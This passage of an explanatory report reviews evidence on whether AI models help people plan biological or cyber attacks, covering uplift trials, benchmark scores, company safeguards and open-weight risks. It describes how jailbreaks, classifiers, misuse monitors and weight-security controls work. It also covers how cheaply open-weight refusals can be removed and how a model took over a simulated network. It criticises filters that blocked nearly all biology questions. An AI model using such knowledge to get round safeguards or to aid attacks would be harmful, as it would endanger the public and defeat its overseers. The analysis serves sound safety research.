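| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.2% |
| Novices with the internet and AI models of mid-2025 | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone (June 2026) | About 54% |

The comparison is approximate, because the people and the models did not all answer the same questions. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models. More than two companies have models with high scores. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model scored 52 per cent on the questions without images, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the same questions.

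These scores are strong evidence that a model can often answer a well-written question about a failed experiment better than a specialist working alone for half an hour. They count against the early argument that chatbots offered nothing beyond a search engine. But experts wrote the questions, and they had already noticed what was wrong and described it in the right technical terms, which a novice has to do before the model can help.

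### The planning studies of early 2024

Researchers usually use the term "uplift study" for a study that compares people with and without a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as its main term because the phrase does not specify how the study works, what quantity it estimates or whether the effect is positive. Early uplift studies mostly measured the quality of a written plan.

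In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND described an exercise in which 15 small teams played attackers. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three, which worked on four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the others also had one of two chatbots. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks, far longer than the students in the MIT classroom exercise had. Experts then graded the plans for how likely they were to work.

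Cells with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only cells, and cells with the other scored slightly higher. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. All the plans had serious flaws. The teams had to use public versions of models from the summer of 2023, which sometimes refused to answer. With only four cells in each condition, the study could have detected a very large effect but would probably have missed a moderate one.

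OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants worked on tasks covering the stages of a biological attack, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent, and specialists marked their answers out of ten. The trial had a randomly assigned control group, although Gupta and colleagues list OpenAI's evaluation among those without one.

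Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. The students gained less, 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift and reported that the differences were not statistically significant.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises OpenAI, objected that this conclusion depended on a statistical choice. OpenAI had compared two groups of people on several outcomes. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely at least one will look significant by chance, so they commonly use a stricter threshold for each. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.005. OpenAI itself noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been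 significant if it had measured only that and made no correction.

OpenAI was not wrong to use the correction, which is standard practice. But it reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss. That makes sense when a false alarm would lead other scientists to waste time pursuing it, but less obviously so in a safety test, where missing a real danger may be the worse mistake. The fairest reading of OpenAI's result is that GPT-4 probably helped a little, especially the experts, and that the trial was too small to show how much.

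### Anthropic's trials of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's planning trials in 2025 found larger effects. In one, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4, published that May, those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent and those with the model averaged 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. The company had found a smaller effect for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and noted that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The 2.5-fold difference fits Amodei's later account of the company's mid-2025 measurements.

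Zhang and colleagues criticise such trials for being small, sometimes with only eight to ten people. Two unusually able or lazy participants can change the average in a group that small. Anthropic also wrote the tasks and the marking scheme and arranged the grading of the plans, so outsiders cannot easily check what a score of 63 per cent represents.

A plan's score is also a poor guide to its chance of working. Suppose nine of a plan's ten steps are perfect but the tenth would ruin the product. A marker who gives each step equal credit will award the plan 90 per cent, although anyone who followed it would fail. The rise from 25 to 63 per cent is therefore good evidence that the model helped people write down more correct steps, but only weak evidence about how many more of them could have obtained a weapon.

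In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates instead of novices. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that those with access to a model averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but no plan was fully workable. This is some of the better evidence that models help experts as well as beginners, at least with planning.

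Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a large effect for novices on a narrower task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. According to Hindustan Times, the institute also said that major models could reliably produce protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. A protocol that specialists judge feasible is more useful than a vague plan, but somebody still has to carry it out.

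### Novices with models at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tried to correct two weaknesses of the earlier planning studies by letting novices use several models together, as a real attacker could, and giving them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten of the 57 participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most completed a single computing task, either with AI or without it.

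Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. On questions about human pathogens, models raised novices' scores from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on the VCT but did worse than them on a test of general molecular biology. The exception among the eight was a long virology task, on which the group without AI scored slightly higher. All participants in that task received the scientific paper that explained the method. Finding the paper may have been the hardest part, in which case a person who could find it would have helped as much as a model.

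The paper's summary gives the overall result as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 18 per cent. In the paper, novices averaged about 5 per cent accuracy without models and just over 17 per cent with them, which is about three and a half times as accurate. That is still a large effect, but novices with models were wrong more than four times out of five.

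Models working alone usually beat novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent and the assisted novices 25 per cent. Many novices tried to check the models' answers, and some presumably replaced right answers with wrong ones. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, people with models beat every model tested alone. Some participants had found some of that exam's questions and answers online, so this result may be unreliable.

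Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce such use. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the figure counts people who did not mention a problem. Several of the benchmarks also deliberately excluded the most hazardous subjects, so the safeguards may have been working as intended when they allowed questions about routine laboratory technique.

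The written part of the study relied on ten people, too few to show much about how the effect varies from person to person. But the gap was so wide and consistent that it is hard to dismiss. Models clearly help novices answer difficult questions at a computer. The study does not establish whether they also help novices with laboratory work.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested this question in a laboratory at Los Alamos. They recruited ten employees who had never done biological laboratory work. All ten could use the internet, and five, chosen at random, could also use ChatGPT o1. Each participant had about three days to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The task is safe and common in research, and involves several skills used in other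 biological work.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their trial was too small for this threefold difference to be statistically significant. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the model group about 26 per cent of the time.

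Those who failed could try again after advice from an expert, and one more person in each group then succeeded. This brought the totals to four of five with the model and two of five without it, although the paper gives the second total as three. By either count, people could often finish the job without AI, which left little room for a model to help. The experts' advice makes the result even harder to interpret.

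The observations are more informative than the numbers. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video, expecting it to suit beginners, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should focus on observing where a model helps or fails and give up on statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. They are right that a table of successes and failures would not have revealed the red-button error. But a government deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is, and measuring that requires testing many more people.

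### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help novices do biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in.

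The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the only virus used was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. The first task tested how well participants handled small volumes of liquid. The next three formed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The last tested measurement. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

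Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five without them (6.6 per cent). This is not evidence of uplift, and it is only weak evidence against it because so few people in either group finished. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have been ahead.

Models seemed to help people start the work and get further with it, but did not help more of them finish within eight weeks. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

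### Reading a null result

The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would finish the core sequence. In a separate survey, specialists and people with good forecasting records expected 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success.

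Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Given the model's assumptions, there is about an 86 per cent probability that the true ratio is above 1, meaning that AI improved the chance of success. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

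If 20 per cent of novices would succeed at some task without AI (an invented baseline), a ratio of 0.74 means that about 15 per cent would succeed with it, so AI would make them worse at the task. A ratio of 1 leaves the figure at 20 per cent, 1.42 raises it to 28 per cent, and 2.62 raises it to 52 per cent. The trial's results are compatible with all of these. A report that the trial found no uplift, or that it found a 40 per cent improvement, gives only one point in a wide range.

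The interval excludes very large effects, such as a fivefold increase, for these people, tasks and models, which nobody had established before. But the models dated from mid-2025, and two of the newest became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that current models could do. The work was easier than a real plot in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials or keep the project secret. It was harder in others, because they could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after the eighth week.

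### Why exams and laboratories disagree

Novices using these models outscored expert virologists on the VCT, but novices using much the same models did no better than the internet group at finishing a sequence of laboratory tasks. The results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Whether better models would close the gap between the results depends on which difference between the tests explains it.

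One possible explanation is that novices' ignorance makes it harder for them to describe a problem or recognise a bad answer. Joe Torres, who led the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture.

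Another is that some skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This supports the old argument about tacit knowledge but also shows one of its limits, because a video can convey some of what people once had to learn by working beside a colleague. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy. The results for growing cells support their argument, but the very low rate of finishing the whole sequence counts against it.

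The most important explanation for the future may be that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working for SecureBio and RAND, found this when they reanalysed the participants' conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original trial had already found it in the DNA task, where models suggested the wrong pieces and materials. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner, but because of these errors they did not get them right more often. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

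If wrong advice caused many of the failures, newer models should help novices more than those of 2025 did. But correct advice prevents only the failures that wrong advice caused, and a person with good instructions may still contaminate his samples. Only another trial could show how much more the newer models help, and no large public trial had repeated the experiment with 2026 models by the time the reanalysis appeared in November.

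Novices may also be the wrong people to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist or a veterinary student already knows how to work in a laboratory and how to recognise an absurd answer. Such people may gain more from a model than novices do, and they start much closer to success, but the public laboratory trials have not included them.

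### From "has shown" to "cannot rule out"

Before 2025, the usual question was whether anyone had shown that a model increased the danger. Peppin and colleagues, for instance, gave weight to early studies that had found no significant effect. During 2025, companies began to ask whether they could rule out the danger. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. None claimed to have proved that its model would.

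Whether a study shows uplift and whether it rules out dangerous uplift can have different answers on the same data. To show uplift, a study needs an interval entirely above 1. To rule out dangerous uplift, it needs an interval entirely below whatever amount counts as dangerous. Active Site's interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, so it doesn't show uplift, and it includes 2, so it doesn't rule out a doubling. If only a fivefold increase counts as dangerous, the trial does rule out dangerous uplift for the models of mid-2025.

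So the new standard still depends on how much uplift would be too much, and the companies have seldom given a number. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is one of the few attempts to connect a trial result with actual harm. Forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repetition of the Active Site trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed guess, not a measurement, but it gives readers some basis for judging how worrying a trial result is.

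The new standard shifts the burden of proof from people who want to restrict a model, where Kapoor and colleagues had put it, to the company that wants to release it. That is reasonable for mass-casualty harm, but a company may be unable to rule out a danger either because its model is very capable or because its trial had only eight people, and its announcement will read the same in both cases. A developer could keep saying "cannot rule out" for years without learning anything. The statement is informative only if the company also publishes how large an effect its tests could have detected.

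### The threshold-exceedance proposal

Gupta and colleagues want researchers to set the rules before a study begins. Their threshold exceedance criteria specify who can take part, which steps a plan must cover, and how much the plans must improve before an evaluator says the model provides material uplift. They tried the criteria on an Amazon model before its release, in a study where 527 participants planned CBRN attacks.

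An improvement counts as material uplift only if it is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, equals at least 10 per cent of the scale, and appears in both of the study's comparisons. One comparison is of plans written from scratch, and the other is of plans that participants wrote without the model on the first day and revised with it on the next.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. The study found the least sign of uplift in biology, the field that worries companies most. Experts rated the instruction that came with chemical plans as expert-level in 69 per cent of cases, slightly more often than for radiological plans, yet the chemical plans showed no confirmed material uplift. A model can evidently give very good instruction without helping people do better than they could with a search engine, so the quality of its answers is not enough to establish uplift.

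The proposal improves on the planning studies of 2024 by having far more participants and by preventing researchers from choosing a convenient definition of uplift after seeing the results. The graders gave the radiological plans about a 20 per cent chance of causing mass casualties and the biological plans less than 3 per cent, but these are opinions about plans that nobody carried out.

In the second comparison, some of any improvement on the second day could come from the extra time rather than the model. People usually improve a plan when they return to it after a night's sleep, and no group revised its plans without the model. Requiring an effect in the other comparison as well guards against mistaking this improvement for uplift.

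But these requirements make it easy to miss a real effect. A chemical plan has about 29 scores, so a Bonferroni correction across all of them would require a p-value below about 0.002 for each. If each of the two comparisons had a hypothetical 60 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, and they were independent, the chance of both detecting it would be only 36 per cent. A model that helped people write plans from scratch but not revise them would also fail the test, though it might be what a beginner wants.

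The criteria can therefore help establish whether uplift has been proved, but they cannot rule it out on their own. A verdict of "no material uplift" in biology should therefore offer little reassurance. Gupta and colleagues could fix this, without changing the rest of their framework, by publishing an interval for the uplift on each kind of weapon and stating in advance how large an effect the interval must exclude.

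### Cyberattacks, where the model does the work

Tests of attacks that take place on a computer avoid much of this difficulty, because the model can attempt the attack itself. Researchers do not have to recruit novices and ask how much a model helped them.

The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network to test how far AI models can get in a cyber attack. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of it, and each step depends on earlier ones. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute gave models the same computing budget and counted the steps they completed without human help. GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. Models completed more steps with a larger budget. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed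 all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later matched Mythos in the institute's cyber tests, according to the PulseAugur headline *GPT-5.5 matches Anthropic's Mythos in cybersecurity tests*.

A complete run here is much closer to a real attack than a good score on the VCT is. The model carried out the attack itself rather than just describing it or helping somebody plan it, so the result did not depend on how well a beginner followed its advice. A person who can only type an instruction would almost never succeed without the model, so even a few successes in ten attempts are a large uplift.

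The simulation was still easier than most real targets because it had no security staff watching for intruders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute's results show that models can take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, but not how they would perform against a bank. The results also don't show how much models would help professional criminals, who already have good tools and could be doing the same thing while attracting less attention.

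Evaluators can now check some biological work on a computer, as they can a cyberattack. In one of SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. The model's versions recovered 82 per cent of the original tools' performance on average. A protein design, however, still has to be tested in a laboratory before anybody knows whether it works.

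## Safeguards and release decisions, 2025 and 2026

### Claude Opus 4

A laboratory trial of uplift takes months, and AI companies have usually released newer models by the time the results appear. They therefore have to choose safeguards before anyone knows how much a model would help an attacker. Anthropic did this on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the stricter precautions that its policy then required for models at the CBRN-3 threshold.

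Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) outlines the evidence. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and it used tools better. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved less, and Anthropic left it under the older ASL-2 protections.

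Anthropic acknowledged that none of this showed Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But its policy required the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so doubt was enough to trigger them. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also decided to introduce the protections early because it expected to make mistakes and wanted time to fix them. It reserved the right to withdraw them if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

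This rule makes sense when a measurement takes longer than a product launch, but the same company wrote it, applied it and could change it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the day of the release, noted that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

The new protections were meant to stop Opus 4 from helping someone through a long weapons project from start to finish, because the experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger lay in repeated help over a long period. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that they were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Most users would hardly have noticed the protections. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical,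 radiological and nuclear ones.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, the first of its products to get that rating. ChatGPT agent could browse websites, run programs and work through a task on a virtual computer. OpenAI had warned in June that it expected its next models to reach this level. Its evidence came mainly from written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting and from experts' assessments, not from watching novices in a laboratory. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

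Because of the rating, OpenAI added training to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to check conversations continuously, and more closely enforced its rules against accounts that seemed to be seeking a weapon. It also offered rewards to outside researchers who found flaws in these safeguards. The company had an extra reason to be cautious about agents, because an agent can search for information and combine it even if the user doesn't understand each step.

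Both companies went ahead with their releases, and the threat category determined which safeguards came with each one. The companies could be cautious about the rating because the safeguards affected few of their customers. Precaution affected many more people in 2026, when Anthropic applied it to nearly everyone who asked a question about biology.

### How companies aim safeguards at a category

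The oldest safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This costs little, but the same model has to screen each request and answer it helpfully, and people look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around this training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because someone planning an attack would need help with many steps. A jailbreak that works only once is much less useful for that, and some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse.

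Companies therefore add classifiers, which are separate models that check what a user asks and what the main model writes, and can stop an answer before the user sees it. To build its classifiers, Anthropic wrote a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, that sorted requests into prohibited ones, clearly acceptable ones, and those that might be legitimate but could also contribute to a weapon. A language model then generated examples of each kind, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. The company can cover a different danger by writing new rules and retraining the classifiers, without changing the main model.

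Slower monitors examine conversations afterwards, which is too late to prevent an answer but gives them time to judge each conversation more accurately. They are useful mainly because a weapons project takes many requests. If a monitor detected one dangerous request in ten (an invented figure) and each detection were independent, someone who made 30 such requests would have about a 96 per cent chance of being noticed at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰).

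Anthropic also pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and it hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for others. When it learns of one, it generates similar examples and retrains the classifiers, a process it expects to take days or weeks. The company says its testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it has fixed those weaknesses. OpenAI runs a comparable programme for its biological safeguards, with a $50,000 bounty, according to Hindustan Times.

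Some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation after checking that it is genuine, has basic security and has obeyed Anthropic's rules. The exemption covers only certain classifiers, and monitoring continues.

Monitoring for misuse conflicts with privacy. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist that an AI company keep no record of what they send. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes cases in which somebody had stolen a business customer's login details, a kind of misuse that is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic's system keeps the records on cloud storage that the customer controls, searches them automatically and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This should work well when a thief is using an honest company's account, but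 it is less convincing when the customer's own staff are misusing the model, since they may also be the reviewers. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and until then it let eligible customers use its Fable models with no data retention.

Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without any of these measures. The ASL-3 standard therefore included more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are large, this limit makes them slow to copy. If they filled 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day (both invented figures), a thief who had already broken in would need 100 days to copy them out, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic designed these controls mainly against criminals and other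 sophisticated non-state groups. A government's intelligence service might still steal the weights, and it could then give the model to that government's weapons programme.

### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

A classifier that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind the ASL-3 filters, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested the filters on 5,000 ordinary conversations. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

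Even a low rate of wrongful blocks affects many people when a service is popular. Suppose ten million people use a model and ten of them are plotters (both numbers are invented). A filter that catches nine of the plotters and wrongly stops 0.38 per cent of everyone else will stop about 38,000 innocent people, who will make up more than 99.9 per cent of those it stops. A blocked request is therefore very weak evidence against the person who made it, just as owning *The Anarchist Cookbook* was. It may be fair to block an answer on such evidence, but not to report the person to the police on that basis alone.

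Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In its announcement, the company wrote that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than would be ideal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, states that the company had blocked almost all questions about biology. Fable 5 passed these questions to a less capable Claude model, which the company calls a fallback, rather than simply refusing them.

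Anthropic released Fable 5 with a crude filter rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months to make the filter more precise. As a result, programmers and office workers got the new model earlier, while patients, students and biologists got an older one. The choice is easy to defend if the older model gives good answers, as it often would to a question about a blood test, but it is harder on a scientist whose problem only the new model could solve.

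The published figures do not show how large this burden was. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology website, reported Anthropic's early estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions led to a fallback. This estimate includes every kind of fallback, even correct ones, and averages over all users. Five per cent could mean that everyone was interrupted once in twenty sessions, or that one user in twenty was interrupted every time. Since the filter blocked nearly all of biology, what biologists experienced must have been much closer to being interrupted every time.

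Anthropic retrained the filter and reported in August that fallbacks on biology questions had dropped by about 85 per cent in its own tests. It did not publish how many fallbacks there were before, or how many dangerous requests the new filter missed. It wrote only that the filter would still generally trigger on harmful material and dual-use research. A filter can produce fewer false alarms by blocking less, so the 85 per cent drop does not by itself show that the filter became better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

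Professional scientists bear most of the remaining burden. After the update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic gives good examples of why legitimate research is hard to separate from dangerous work. People who make live vaccines have to grow the microbe they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that checks only the request may be unable to distinguish this work from an attacker's, and Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look ordinary.

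Vetted access means judging the person who makes a request instead of the request itself. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI companies can rely partly on procedures that drug companies already use for dangerous materials, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. This approach suits a large drug company with a safety office, but a graduate student, a small laboratory or a university in a poor country may have an equally good reason to ask and find it much harder to prove.

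### Why open weights are the hard case

A developer that releases the weights gives up classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access, and users can retrain the model to undo its refusals.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Testing whether the finished model refused dangerous questions would have revealed little about what people could modify it to do. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in hazardous biology and cyberattacks, then tested the result. It performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High in both categories. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance what such models could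 do. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This is the right kind of test, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are released, even if somebody later makes it more dangerous. But the result depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker, including one who returns to the same weights a few years later with better methods. The comparisons are also less reassuring than they seem, because o3 had by then outscored most of the expert virologists on the VCT, and a model could rank below it and still be fairly capable. Comparing each release only with earlier open-weight models can hide a gradual rise in risk.

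Few developers test open-weight models in ways suited to them. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four kinds of testing for these models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four proposals, and most met none. Government review may not fill this gap. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported that the American government's new voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once released, though little about the programme is public.

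In 2026, Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that the safeguards on open-weight models were trivial and cheap to remove, and judged that many capable actors could remove them. The models the team tested were about as capable as the leading hosted ones. Guerra thinks developers should try to make safeguards that resist tampering, but is unsure whether anyone will ever succeed.

This finding also affects the case for safeguards on hosted models. If an open-weight model can give a plotter nearly the same help, blocking his questions to Claude or ChatGPT reduces the danger very little, while a biologist whose harmless question is blocked is hindered just as much. The safeguards protect most when the best hosted models are well ahead of open-weight ones. Companies that compete on ability tend to believe their newest models are ahead, so they have a reason to restrict those most and relax the restrictions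 as others catch up. However, a plotter who lacks technical skill might never get an open-weight model running, and safeguards on the popular hosted services would still stop him.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, because open weights also make important research possible. One way to keep that benefit is to leave the most dangerous material out of a model's training data, as Soice and colleagues had recommended after their MIT classroom exercise. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained new models on data from which they had filtered text about dual-use biology. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They remained poor at hazardous biology even after extensive retraining, and withstood over ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

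Filtering has limits. The models in the experiment were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and they could still use dangerous information if somebody included it with the question. A model that can search the web might find that information itself. The developer also has to decide what to remove before training begins, and cannot later restore that knowledge for a vaccine researcher with a vetted account, whereas it could switch off a classifier for them. Filtering is even less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing a good one.

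### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, giving the public smaller versions first. Anthropic instead gave the public and vetted users equally capable versions, with different limits on what each group could use them for.

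Biologists without access to Mythos 5.1 were missing a capable tool for designing proteins. Anthropic asked the model to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Nearly half worked, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent typical in the field. Users who asked Fable 5.1 about this kind of research still got answers from a weaker model. Anthropic and the US government had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, but at launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

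Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help create chemical or biological weapons in order to decide which safeguards it needed. Experts questioned the model, and Anthropic ran automated tests on it. Biologists with doctorates also joined AI specialists in a planning exercise to test whether the model could match human specialists, which bears directly on CB-2, the threshold for a model that could replace a world-leading expert. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk tier, and kept the same biological safeguards. It similarly judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

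Anthropic's claims had become much stronger since Opus 4. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections. In August 2026 it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, with abilities "they could not find anywhere else". A model can do this and still fall short of CB-2, because it can help a science graduate a great deal without replacing a leading specialist. But the announcement gave no figures for the uplift, and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

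A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is also hard to check, because nobody can safely test the whole process. A planning exercise is a reasonable substitute, but the decision then depends largely on expert judgement by the company that sells the model.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR access like that of its own employees. METR will publish its risk assessments, and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. Outsiders with this access can check claims that Anthropic will not publish because they would help attackers or competitors. They can report that a decision was wrong, but the announcement does not say that they can stop a release.

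### Restricted hacking abilities

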